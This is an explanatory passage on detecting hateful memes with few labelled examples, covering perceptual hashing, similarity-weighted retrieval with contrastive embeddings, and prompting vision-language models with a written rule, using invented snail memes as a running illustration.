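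The AHA-Memes annotators were native Arabic speakers working for one company, and they had several rounds of training while the researchers refined the guidelines. Their high kappa shows that a team can learn to apply a rule consistently, but people outside the team might still reject the rule, and the team might misread some dialects and in-jokes. Agreement was lower, at 0.75, on the type of attack in a hateful meme.

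Some teams deal with disagreement by dropping the disputed memes. Xing and colleagues had three models label each candidate, sent people the cases where the models disagreed, and excluded those that stayed ambiguous. Three graduates then voted on the remaining 3,179 memes, which cut the set to 2,455. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes many of the borderline cases that a moderator most needs help with. A small team would do better to leave disputed memes out of the eight examples and save them to test the rule.

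### One wrong label in eight

One wrong label makes up 12.5% of a set of eight examples, but only 0.0125% of a set of 8,000, where thousands of correct labels outweigh it. In a small set, the damage can be greater than that percentage implies, because each example may be the only one of its kind. If someone labels post 7 harmful, no other example in the set shows that mocking the meme is allowed.

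Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured this effect on text by giving a commercial classification model, Jev, three correctly labelled examples with each item and then changing the labels. The test used items that Jev got right about 92% of the time. One wrong label lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points, but two lowered it by 11.4 and three by 38.2. In a related test, removing the last correct example lowered accuracy by 10 points more than removing the second. Wrong labels also did more damage than missing ones, so a team that can't settle a label should leave the example out.

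*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives an idea of the worst case for labelling errors. Eight correctly labelled examples raised a small language model's average accuracy on eight text tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%, but eight examples with flipped labels lowered it to 52.8%.

A small set is cheap to check. Kmainasi and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 5,000 memes, or 80 cents each. At ten times that rate, checking eight examples would cost $64.

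### Test examples and uncounted labels

The team also has to set aside some labelled posts for testing, because a detector's score on the examples it learned from doesn't reliably show how well it will do on new posts. Suppose the team has 28 labelled posts and uses eight to adapt the detector and 20 to test it, ten of them harmful. If the detector catches nine of those ten, its true recall could plausibly be from 55% to nearly 100%. The test shouldn't include altered copies of the eight examples, since they are too easy to recognise.

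A test set stops being a fair test once the team uses it to choose between prompts. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good and each gets 80% of posts right. If their errors are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them scores ten out of ten on a ten-post test. The team would pick that prompt for its perfect score, but the prompt would still get only 80% of new posts right. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) also points out that with few test examples, noise can hide which prompt is better.

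Researchers can avoid this by choosing prompts on a large labelled set, but then they are no longer doing few-shot learning. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that many earlier studies had chosen prompts this way. Choosing prompts using only the few examples provided worked barely better than picking one at random. The paper concluded that earlier work might have greatly overestimated what language models can learn from a few examples.

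Some other few-shot results also depend on extra labels. The best "5-shot" result in AHA-Memes uses five examples per meme, but the system picks them from 3,500 labelled memes, and five random examples did barely better than none. Jiang and colleagues used thousands of older memes to build their guide to how people design harmful ones. Both methods are legitimate, since a large platform already has plenty of old labels. But the results show what a detector can do with few examples in each prompt or few *new* labels, so a team starting without any labels shouldn't expect to match them.

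### Labels and examples made by machine

If people can label only a few posts, a model might label the rest. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label about 26,000 comments, and trained four small classifiers on 24,774 of these labels. Three of the four performed better than when trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and macro-F1 for one of them rose from 72.6% to 77.1%. When trained on 3,800 labels from either GPT-5.2 or people, the classifiers mostly had close results.

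This is surprising, because people also labelled 5,000 of the comments and agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels. But there were far more machine labels, and the human training labels were noisy too, because most of those comments had only one labeller each. When the classifiers trained on machine labels made mistakes, they more often did so with high confidence, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would catch fewer of these mistakes. The researchers still relied on people to label the test set.

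Other studies find machine labels useful but imperfect. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes media-bias classifiers that were trained on the majority vote of several models and performed about as well as those trained on expert labels. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched 86.4% of human labels on machine-written text. It labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, so a detector trained on its labels would be too strict.

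All of these studies used text and mostly covered familiar kinds of content. A new coded symbol is a much harder case. If the snail meme wasn't in a model's training data, the model may label every example harmless, and thousands of its labels would only repeat the mistake. People therefore need to explain what the symbol means, through the rule and the first few examples, before a model can usefully label more.

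Models can also make new examples. Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025), in *Labels or Input?*, used them to produce 2,479 harmless memes that resemble hateful ones in the Hateful Memes dataset. One model described the images, and a second used the descriptions to pick out memes in which only the caption was hateful. A third wrote a neutral caption to suit each image, and an image generator produced a new meme with a similar picture. The aim was to stop a detector from treating any picture of a Muslim, for example, as a sign of hate.

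The researchers report that detectors improved when trained on the larger set. Some of the gain may simply come from having more data, since the training set grew from about 9,560 memes to 11,060. Every generated meme was also harmless, so a detector could learn to treat the look of AI-generated images as a sign that a meme is harmless. That would be a serious weakness, because people now make hateful memes with the same tools. A neutral caption is also an easy kind of near miss. For the snail meme, this method would produce many versions of post 5 but none of posts 6 or 7.

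## Comparing new posts with stored examples

A platform with one labelled meme can find copies of it without training a model. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the image and compares it with the hash of every new upload. A similar comparison can also find related posts that aren't copies, but this is much harder because it has to capture what a meme means as well as what it looks like.

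### Finding copies with a perceptual hash

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies of a file. A perceptual hash also finds slightly altered ones. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator, illustrates a simple version:

1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it, which removes fine detail.
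2. Divide it into a grid and average the brightness within each square.
3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average of the whole grid, and 0 for each darker one.
4. Join the digits row by row.

If a grid had only four squares, with brightnesses of 200, 180, 40 and 60, the average would be 120 and the hash would be 1100. Brightening the whole picture by 20 would raise the average to 140 and leave the hash unchanged.

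To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. This count is the Hamming distance, and the software reports a match if it is no higher than a chosen threshold. For example, suppose a 4 × 4 grid gives post 1 from the invented snail memes, the doorstep snail captioned "Another Veldian has moved in. Fetch the salt", the hash 0011 0110 1100 1001. Someone reposts it with a small logo near the bottom, and the new hash is 0011 0110 1100 1011. Only the fifteenth digit differs, so the distance is 1 and the copy matches at a threshold of 2.

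Platforms use longer hashes. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse, and Microsoft licenses it to eligible organisations. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (Davis and Rosen, 2019) announced that Meta, then called Facebook, was releasing its own method, PDQ, for anyone to use. PDQ describes an image as a mixture of wave patterns, keeps 256 values for the coarser patterns, and writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for the rest. The hashes of two unrelated images differ in about 128 of the 256 digits on average. PDQ's developers recommend treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in 30 digits or fewer.

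Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested this threshold on about 226,000 images that Australian police had seized in child abuse investigations. After a change of file format, 99.96% of the images still matched. Adding a short word in one corner usually changed fewer than 20 digits of the hash. But a large opaque logo pushed just over half of the images past the threshold, and cropping away less than 5% of a picture could do the same. Even with extra hashes for each image, the team would have needed a threshold of nearly 60 to catch cropped copies, which would also have let in more false matches.

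At the normal threshold, false matches between unrelated pictures are rare. *SoK* (2023), a review of moderation on encrypted services, gives 3 in 100 million as the lowest known rate. Even at that rate, the 4.5 billion images people shared daily on WhatsApp in 2017 would produce about 135 false matches a day. For memes, false matches between similar pictures are a much bigger problem.

### Shared databases and wrong entries

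Hashes let companies use each other's labelled examples to protect their users. Davis and Rosen explain that when Facebook finds terrorist propaganda, it hashes the material in several ways and shares the hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Other members can then look for copies without receiving the original. GIFCT's *Insight* (2023) describes a match as a reason to review a post under the company's own rules, so members can share examples without adopting the same policy. TikTok, Snap and Roblox were among seven companies that joined GIFCT in 2025, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

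Most hateful memes fall outside this system, because the database covers terrorism and violent extremism. In 2022 Ofcom knew of shared databases for only two other kinds of material, child sexual abuse and intimate images posted without consent. A platform that wants to block copies of an ordinary racist meme therefore mostly depends on its own list.

A wrong label on such a list does damage every time someone posts a copy of the image. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, describes one case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Meta's reviewers mistakenly listed a cartoon criticising police violence as material from a criminal organisation, even though two reviewers had to agree before listing an image of this kind. The software then removed copies of the cartoon across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won. The successful appeals triggered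 an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still on the list a month later, when the Board took up the case. A more accurate hash would not have helped, because the matching had worked as designed.

### The Christchurch video

In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. The company's classifiers did not detect the video. Rosen (2019) explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the classifiers would have needed large volumes of this kind of material to learn from, and such attacks are rare. Matching needed only one copy, because once Facebook had hashed the original, its software could search the whole site for the video.

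Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these, roughly 80%, before anyone could see them, and removed the other 300,000 or so after people had posted them. These figures leave out any copies Facebook hadn't found, so it must have blocked a lower share of all uploads. The company later said it had removed 4.5 million items related to the attack, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

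Many of the 300,000 got through because people had changed the video. Some repeatedly edited it to defeat the software, while others filmed a television or recorded their screens without meaning to evade it. Rosen counted more than 800 visually distinct versions, and Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that the company shared them all through the GIFCT database. Facebook also began matching the soundtrack, which had often survived when the picture had changed too much to match, but this method doesn't work for still memes because they have no sound.

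Facebook had also made the task easier by banning every copy of the video, even those in news reports or shared to condemn the attack, so the software didn't have to detect why someone had posted it. The rule for the snail memes, however, allows people to show a hateful meme to report on it or criticise it, so a correct match isn't enough to establish that a post breaks the rule.

### When the picture and the message come apart

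Suppose the software compares three new posts with the stored hash of post 1, again with a threshold of 2.

| New post | Hash | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 with a small logo | 0011 0110 1100 1011 | 1 | Correct match |
| Doorstep snail: "My parcel, three weeks late" | 0111 0110 1100 1001 | 1 | Wrong match |
| Drawing of snails queuing at the Veldian border: "Call pest control" | 1010 0011 0101 1100 | 8 | Harmful post missed |

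The parcel joke matches because a caption changes only a small part of the picture. A stricter threshold can't fix this, since the joke is exactly as close to post 1 as the real copy is. This behaviour is useful for grouping memes by template. *Social Meme-ing* does this by covering the captions and trimming the borders before hashing, then linking images whose 64-digit hashes differ in at most 10 digits.

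One remedy is to read the caption as well. Facebook's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) describes an image matcher that also checks the text in the picture, because a small change of wording can turn a false claim into a true one. *PIXELMOD* (Paudel, Ling and colleagues, 2024) combined hashes with text reading to find misleading images on Twitter that might need a warning label. Reading the caption would separate the parcel joke from post 1. It would help less with post 7, where someone has written "Grown man, scared of his neighbours" across the hateful meme, because the original caption is still there.

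The drawing, by contrast, has the same message as post 1, but half of its digits differ, as expected for two unrelated pictures. Ofcom points out that a hash measures whether two images are similar, and two very different photographs of the same hamburger are not. Facebook's 2020 system could partly overcome this by looking for particular objects against a new background. That should help when somebody pastes a known caricature from one meme into another, but it would not connect a photograph of a snail with a drawing of a queue.

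### Voting by the nearest examples

An embedding can make that connection, at least in principle, because the model that produces it has learned something about what pictures and words mean. The detector that Mei and colleagues built in 2023 turns each meme into a list of 1,024 numbers. The usual measure of how close two such lists are is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b).

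The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96.

To classify a new post, the detector finds the most similar stored examples and takes a vote weighted by similarity. Each harmful example adds its similarity to the total, and each harmless one subtracts it. The detector then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)), so a positive total gives a score above 0.5.

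Suppose someone posts the doorstep snail with the caption "The Veldian embassy has finally rung back". The post mocks a government office, which the rule allows. The table shows the votes of the post's five nearest neighbours in two imaginary embeddings, one that reflects the rule well and one made for general use.

| Stored example | Label | Vote in an embedding that fits the rule | Vote in a general-purpose embedding |
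|---|---|---|---|
| Snail: "The Veldian government answers my letter" | Harmless | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Snail: "My parcel, three weeks late" | Harmless | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Snail: "Another Veldian has moved in. Fetch the salt" | Harmful | +0.60 | +0.92 |
| Snail with a Veldian flag: "They get everywhere" | Harmful | +0.55 | +0.85 |
| Drawing of snails at the Veldian border | Harmful | +0.50 | +0.50 |
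| Total | | −0.20 | +0.42 |
| Score | | 0.45 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector passes the post in the first embedding and wrongly flags it in the second. A simple count of labels would have flagged it in both, by three to two. Weighting the votes by similarity therefore prevents the error in the first embedding but not in the second, because the weights depend on how well the embedding captures similarity.

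### Why harmless twins end up side by side

General-purpose models learn to place memes with similar subjects close together. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with their captions, which rewards recognising a snail, a doorstep or the name of a country but offers little reward for noticing that a caption and a picture together insult somebody. A hateful meme therefore ends up close to its benign confounder, a harmless meme with the same caption or picture.

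A classifier trained on hateful memes can still place them close to their confounders. Mei and colleagues showed this for HateCLIPper, a detector built on CLIP, using three hateful memes with two confounders each, chosen to illustrate their method. In HateCLIPper's embedding, the similarity between a hateful meme and its confounder ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, and the detector classified all three hateful memes as harmless. Their own training brought all of these similarities below −0.5. In a slightly broader check on 24 confounder memes, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, a difference of four memes.

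### Training the embedding to separate them

Their method, retrieval-guided contrastive learning, leaves CLIP's weights alone and trains a small network that converts its output into a new embedding. For each training meme, the software searches the rest of the training set for useful comparisons. It then moves the meme closer to one example and away from several others:

- It pulls the meme towards the most similar meme with the *same* label. For a hateful meme, this is the hateful meme it already resembles most.
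- It pushes the meme away from the most similar meme with the *opposite* label, which is often its own confounder.
- It also pushes the meme away from the other opposite-label memes in the current batch of 64, which are mostly unrelated to it.

The software repeats the search after each pass through the data, because the nearest examples change as the embedding does. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

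loss = −log [ e^p ÷ (e^p + sum of e^n) ],

where *p* is the meme's similarity to the same-label example, and the sum has one term for its similarity *n* to each opposite-label meme. Suppose there is only one opposite-label meme, a confounder with a similarity of 0.9, while the same-label example has 0.6. The loss is −log(1.82 ÷ (1.82 + 2.46)), or about 0.85. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and cuts the confounder's to −0.8, the loss falls to about 0.17. The researchers add this to the ordinary classification loss, so the same training run also produces a normal classifier.

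Both kinds of close comparison helped, but each raised accuracy on Hateful Memes by less than two percentage points. The full method reached 78.8%, compared with 77.3% without the similar same-label examples and 77.1% without the similar opposite-label ones.

The full method's classifier reached an AUROC of 87.0% on Hateful Memes, a record when the paper first appeared in 2023. Flamingo-80B, a model about 200 times larger, had scored 86.6%, and HateCLIPper had scored 85.5%. Voting by the ten nearest examples did almost as well as the classifier, at 86.7%, which shows that the new embedding had largely separated the two classes. However, the system was trained on thousands of memes from the same dataset as the test.

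### Adding examples without retraining

A platform would like to store a few examples of a new meme without retraining the embedding. Mei and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained the embedding on HarM's Covid-19 memes and used a vote among stored examples to classify memes from Hateful Memes. The stored examples came first from HarM and then from Hateful Memes. The table gives the AUROC of the vote.

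| Embedding trained on | Stored examples from | HateCLIPper | With contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarM | HarM | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| HarM | Hateful Memes | 54.4% | 66.6% |
| Hateful Memes | Hateful Memes | 84.6% | 86.7% |

With the new method, storing relevant examples raised the score by 6.6 points, and training on the relevant data raised it by another 20.1. Storing relevant examples didn't help with HateCLIPper's embedding. If an embedding puts hateful and harmless memes in the same place, adding labelled examples adds votes for both labels and doesn't help tell them apart.

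The test also used far more than a few examples. The database held all 8,500 labelled training memes from Hateful Memes, and the detector still classified only 59.9% of a balanced test set correctly. The researchers are right that a team can update such a system without retraining it, but their experiment gives little reason to expect eight new examples to work. However, switching from Covid-19 memes to racist and sexist ones is a much bigger change than switching from one version of a hateful meme to the next, so this was a harder test.

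Later embeddings transfer better. Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, applied similar training to Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, after first tuning the model itself, and reached an AUROC of 91.1% on Hateful Memes. Their results without retraining improved even more:

| Tested on | Trained on the other dataset, classifier only | Trained on the other dataset, voting with relevant examples | Trained on the same dataset, voting |
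|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 59.5% | 77.1% | 90.8% |
| HarM | 57.9% | 88.8% | 93.2% |

Storing the relevant memes recovered most of the gain that retraining would have brought on HarM, and just over half of it on Hateful Memes. The confounders probably explain much of the difference, because they give many of the test memes a close neighbour with the opposite label. A new variant with many near misses, like the snail, is likely to behave more like Hateful Memes.

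The stored examples again came from entire training sets, about 3,000 memes for HarM and 8,500 for Hateful Memes. Accuracy kept improving until each vote included about 20 neighbours, which is a problem for anyone with only a few examples. Suppose a database contains one example of a new harmful meme and thousands of older posts. A near-copy arrives with a similarity of 0.95 to that example, and its next nine neighbours are harmless posts with similarities of 0.50. The total is 0.95 − 4.50, or −3.55, which gives a score of about 0.03, so the detector labels the post harmless even though its closest match is the harmful example. A team could avoid this by counting fewer neighbours, or by keeping the new examples in a separate database and flagging any post that is similar enough to a harmful one.

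Other researchers still build on the same ideas. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) trains a classifier by pushing difficult memes away from their nearest neighbours of the opposite class, and *Retrieval Augmented Enhanced Dual Co-Attention Framework* (2026) uses a similarity-weighted vote for Bengali memes. *MIND* (2025) gives the neighbours to a vision-language model as context for its judgement.

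### When a stored example is enough

One stored hash is usually enough to match an altered copy, unless people crop or redraw the image. If they alter it heavily, a team can add each new version as it appears, as Facebook did with the Christchurch video. This works best when nearly every copy breaks the rule, whatever the poster's purpose.

Matching a post that has a new caption or picture with stored examples requires an embedding that already reflects the kind of attack, such as comparing a people to vermin. Even that may not be enough for a coded symbol, like the snail emojis over the family's faces in post 4. If the embedding doesn't capture what the emojis mean, it will place the post among ordinary family photographs, and storing the post as a harmful example could cause the detector to flag those photographs.

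Before relying on the new examples, a team can check this by removing each labelled post from the database in turn and seeing whether the remaining examples classify it correctly. If the hateful snail posts are closest to each other, and the jokes and news reports are closest to one another, the embedding is probably good enough. If post 1's nearest neighbour is the parcel joke, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the embedding has to change. The result is only rough with eight posts, but the check takes very little effort.

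Training the 2023 system took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card, so finding enough labels is a bigger obstacle to changing it than computing time. The smallest dataset on which Mei and colleagues tried their method had 445 training memes about the 2016 American election. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.1%, or about seven more correct answers on 149 test memes. Calling every meme offensive would have scored 61.1%. With only eight new labels, a team would have to train on them together with thousands of older ones, or use a method that changes far fewer parameters.

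The team must also recompute the embedding of every stored example after retraining, because the old embeddings can't be compared with the new ones. This is easy if it has kept the memes themselves. It must likewise recompute every stored hash if it changes the hash function, and Ofcom warns that an organisation that has kept only the hashes may have to rebuild its database from scratch.

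## Giving a model a written rule and a few examples

A written rule can explain the meaning of a coded symbol, such as the snail emoji, in one sentence. Some models can take such a rule and a few labelled posts as input and apply the rule to a new post without retraining.

### Meta's Few-Shot Learner

Meta announced an early system of this kind, Few-Shot Learner, in December 2021. According to Meta, the company trained it first on billions of general language examples, then on posts it had labelled over the years as breaking its rules or coming close, and finally on short texts explaining a new policy. To judge a post, the system takes three inputs:

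- the whole post, including its text, image and links
- information about the rule, such as its definition
- labelled examples to serve as demonstrations, if the team has any.

A team can give the system the rule alone, add fewer than 50 labelled examples, or fine-tune it on a small training set.

Few-Shot Learner treats classification as deciding whether one statement follows from another, which is called entailment. For example, "Three children are playing football" entails "Children are playing". *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (2019) had already proposed sorting texts this way. Unlike an ordinary classifier, an entailment model can use a new label as soon as someone writes a sentence that describes it.

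In Meta's example, someone professes love for an ethnic group in a post, then says that this was a joke and that the whole group should be dead and buried. The system adds the sentence "This is hate speech" after the post and judges whether that sentence follows from the post. For the snail memes, a team might use the sentence "This post compares Veldians to pests".

Meta tried the system on posts that only hint at their meaning. One was "Vaccine or DNA changer?", which discourages vaccination without making a direct claim. Another was "Does that guy need all of his teeth?", which comes close to inciting violence. Meta also suggested running a draft rule through the system to find borderline posts, so that policy staff could review them before settling the rule's wording.

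Wired's *Facebook Says Its New AI Can Identify More Problems Faster* (2021) reported Meta's estimate that it could now automate enforcing a new rule in about six weeks, down from about six months, but noted that the company had not released details of Few-Shot Learner's performance. Meta says that harmful posts made up a smaller share of views after it introduced the system, but it gives no recall, precision or other error rate. Meta's *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* credits the fall in hate speech to Few-Shot Learner together with existing classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to the News Feed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall was due to Few-Shot Learner.

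### What the 12% gain measured

Meta published one comparison, saying that its method beat other few-shot methods by 12% on average and by up to 55%. These figures come from *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021), which tested the entailment method on 18 standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. None of the tasks involved images. Wang, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned a fairly small language model separately for each task, on eight examples per class, whereas Meta says that Few-Shot Learner doesn't need fine-tuning. The 12% is therefore evidence for the entailment idea, but it doesn't measure how well the deployed system handles memes.

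One task was to detect hate speech in tweets. With eight examples per class, the entailment method classified 76.6% of the tweets correctly, compared with 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 66.8% for giving every tweet the more common label. With all 3,000 training tweets, both methods exceeded 94%. The entailment method's improvement over always giving the more common label was only about a third as large with 16 labelled tweets as with 3,000.

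The wording of the label also made a difference:

| Sentence added to each tweet | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "This tweet contains offensive words" | 83.2% |
| "This tweet contains hate speech" | 82.6% |
| "It is hate speech" | 76.6% |
| "It is peace and love" | 74.3% |

The second and third sentences mean nearly the same thing, but their scores differ by six points. "It is peace and love" makes no sense as a label for hate speech, yet it scored almost as high as "It is hate speech". The model must have learned from the sixteen labels to associate the sentence with hateful tweets, regardless of its meaning. Without examples, a model can't make up for a badly worded rule in this way, so a team that supplies only a rule should try several wordings on labelled posts before relying on one.

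### A complete prompt

Most current vision-language models can follow a rule without Meta's special training. A team writes a prompt containing the rule, the demonstrations and the new post. This one is for the snail memes, with descriptions in brackets where the real prompt would contain images:

> Decide whether the new post breaks the rule below. Consider the picture and the words together. Answer with one word, "harmful" or "harmless".
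>
> Rule: Posts must not use snails to degrade people for being Veldian. Some people use snails, including the snail emoji, as a code for Veldians. Posts may show such a meme to report on it or criticise it. Jokes about slow services and criticism of the Veldian government are allowed.
>
> Example 1: (a snail on a doorstep) "Another Veldian has moved in. Fetch the salt". Answer: harmful
>
> Example 2: (the same snail) "My parcel, three weeks late". Answer: harmless
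>
> Example 3: (a family photograph with a snail emoji over each face) No caption. Answer: harmful
>
> Example 4: (the meme from example 1 with new writing across it) "Grown man, scared of his neighbours". Answer: harmless
>
> New post: (a removal van outside a house, with a snail emoji on the front door) "They've taken number 12 as well. Lock up your lettuces". Answer:

The model continues the text by choosing a likely next word. The correct answer here is "harmful", although the post never mentions Veldia and doesn't resemble any of the examples. The rule supplies the missing fact that the emoji stands for Veldians.

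Software can also turn the answer into a score. Suppose the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.30 as the next word and "harmless" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing 0.30 by 0.40, the total for the two permitted answers, gives a score of 0.75. The team can then set a threshold, as with any other classifier.

The prompt that Kmainasi and colleagues used for Arabic memes has a similar structure, with a definition of hate, a guide for deciding and a fixed answer format. It also includes a warning that software extracted the meme's text and may have misread some of it, and an instruction never to refuse, because a model that declines to discuss hateful material can't be used to detect it.

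### Early results with Flamingo

Models learn to use prompts like this from ordinary web pages. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained *Flamingo*, a family of vision-language models, partly on 43 million pages that mix pictures with text. They then put labelled memes from the Hateful Memes dataset into the prompt. The table shows the AUROC of Flamingo-9B and the largest model, Flamingo-80B. The example counts are totals across all classes, and the eight-example score comes from Cao and colleagues.

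| Labelled memes in the prompt | Flamingo-9B | Flamingo-80B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0% | 46.4% |
| 4 | 62.7% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 63.9% | – |
| 32 | 63.5% | 70.0% |

The prompts for the top row contained two written examples without their images, so those scores are not quite zero-shot in the usual sense. These examples seem to have misled the largest model, which ranked the memes slightly worse than random guessing would. Four complete examples raised its score by 22 points, but another 28 examples added only 1.4 points. Flamingo-9B gained nothing from more than eight examples.

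These results were weak even in 2022. CLIP had scored 66.1% without any examples, more than Flamingo-9B scored with 32. Fine-tuning the largest Flamingo on the dataset raised its score to 86.6%. The comparison favours fine-tuning, which used thousands of labels instead of 32, but it shows that the model could learn much more about these memes than it did from a prompt.

The choice of examples could matter more than their number. Cao and colleagues tested OPT-30B, a text-only language model, on descriptions of memes from HarM. They ran the test with five random sets of examples, each containing four harmful and four harmless memes. The average AUROC was 59.3%, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Testing with only one set could easily have led to the conclusion that the model was useless, or that it worked quite well.

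### Choosing examples by picture and caption

Kmainasi and colleagues chose examples for each new meme by searching a pool of 3,500 labelled memes from AHA-Memes. They tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model.

Their system ranks the whole pool twice, once by how similar the text is and once by how similar the image is. It can't simply add the two similarities, because a value of 0.7 might be high for captions and ordinary for pictures. It therefore uses only the positions in the two rankings, a method called reciprocal rank fusion:

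score = 1 ÷ (60 + text rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + image rank).

Suppose the pool contains these three memes:

| Stored meme | Text rank | Image rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same caption, unrelated picture | 1 | 200 | 0.020 |
| Same picture, unrelated caption | 150 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Similar caption and similar picture | 8 | 12 | 0.029 |

The third meme gets the highest score, although it isn't first in either ranking. Adding 60 to each rank prevents a single first place from outweighing everything else. The system puts the highest-scoring memes into the prompt, each with its image, text and correct label, and places the most similar one last, next to the new meme.

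The researchers compared this method with simpler ways of choosing examples. Without any examples, the model's macro-F1 was 64.3%.

| How the system chose examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.7% | 63.7% | 64.8% |
| By text | 57.9% | 65.9% | 68.8% |
| By image | 57.7% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| By both rankings | 57.4% | 66.9% | 70.8% |

A single example made the model worse, however the system chose it, possibly because the prompt then shows only one of the two labels, which may push the model towards that answer. Liu found an extreme form of this problem in small text models when all eight examples had the same label. Qwen3-VL-2B, a smaller version of the model, did best with three examples (68.4%) and slightly worse with five (67.1%), so more examples don't always help.

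Fine-tuning a low-rank adapter for Qwen3-VL-8B on all 3,500 memes gave a macro-F1 of 76.8%. The published accuracy and recall make it possible to work out what these scores mean for the 1,000 test memes, of which 337 were hateful:

| Method | Hateful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 107 | 27 | 31.8% | 80% |
| Rule and five retrieved examples | 153 | 45 | 45.4% | 77% |
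| Fine-tuning on 3,500 memes | 221 | 87 | 65.6% | 72% |

The five examples helped the model catch 46 more hateful memes but also led to 18 more false alarms. Many platforms would find that worthwhile, though the model still missed more than half of the hateful memes.

A stronger model could bring the same improvement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.1% with only the rule, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B with five retrieved examples. When the researchers examined its mistakes, they found that it usually read the Arabic dialect correctly and recognised the template, but missed hateful memes because it took implied attacks on a sect, a religion or women for humour. Asking it to explain its reasoning in Arabic before answering raised its score only to 72.6%. Its main difficulty was deciding where a joke becomes an attack, which a more precise rule or a well-chosen near-miss example might help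 with.

The experiment doesn't show how much the order of the examples matters, because the researchers describe only one order, with the most similar meme last. Alayrac and colleagues warn that in-context learning is highly sensitive to details of the examples. Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders. A team could test a sample of posts with several of these orders and have a person review any post for which the model's answer changes.

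### When examples hide what a model knows

Examples in a prompt can also lead a model to miss hate that it would otherwise recognise. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a case in which LLaVA-7B, an older open model, judged a meme that joked about the Holocaust. Without labelled memes in the prompt, the model identified Nazi soldiers in the photograph and called the meme hateful. With three labelled memes and explanations added, it described a harmless black-and-white photograph of people from the past and called the meme non-hateful.

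None of the three examples contained such historical imagery. The researchers argue that the model copied superficial patterns in the examples and relied too little on its prior knowledge. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single meme. The comparison was also flawed because the prompt without labelled memes included a sample answer of "non-hateful" to show the format. One sentence of the analysis describes the change backwards, but according to the printed answers and the rest of the discussion, the examples made the model miss the hate.

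This case is a reason to test for the failure, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in current models. After adding examples about snails to a working detector, a team should test it on older kinds of hateful meme before using it. If it now misses some of them, the team can keep the snail examples in a separate prompt and flag a post when the model labels it harmful under either prompt.

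### Rules and examples on real posts

Newer models do much better on live material. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts with text and images from the social network Bluesky. Two researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. A quarter of the posts were sampled at random from the whole network, which is rare in this field.

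They tried two ways of telling a model what to remove. One was the written policy, about 3,000 words long. The other was about 100 past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service, with ten examples for each of nine labels and ten safe posts. The table gives the results on the random posts, using the full policy and the best way of choosing examples.

| Model | Policy: precision | Policy: recall | Examples: precision | Examples: recall |
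|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 53% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 31% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 27% | 88% |

Bluesky's own system made no false alarms on these posts but caught only 12% of the harmful ones. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 60% on harmful posts with the policy and 59% with the examples, compared with 22% for Bluesky. The examples raised recall considerably for Gemma 4 and GPT-5.6 but lowered precision. Only about 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were harmful, so catching one more changes recall by nearly four points.

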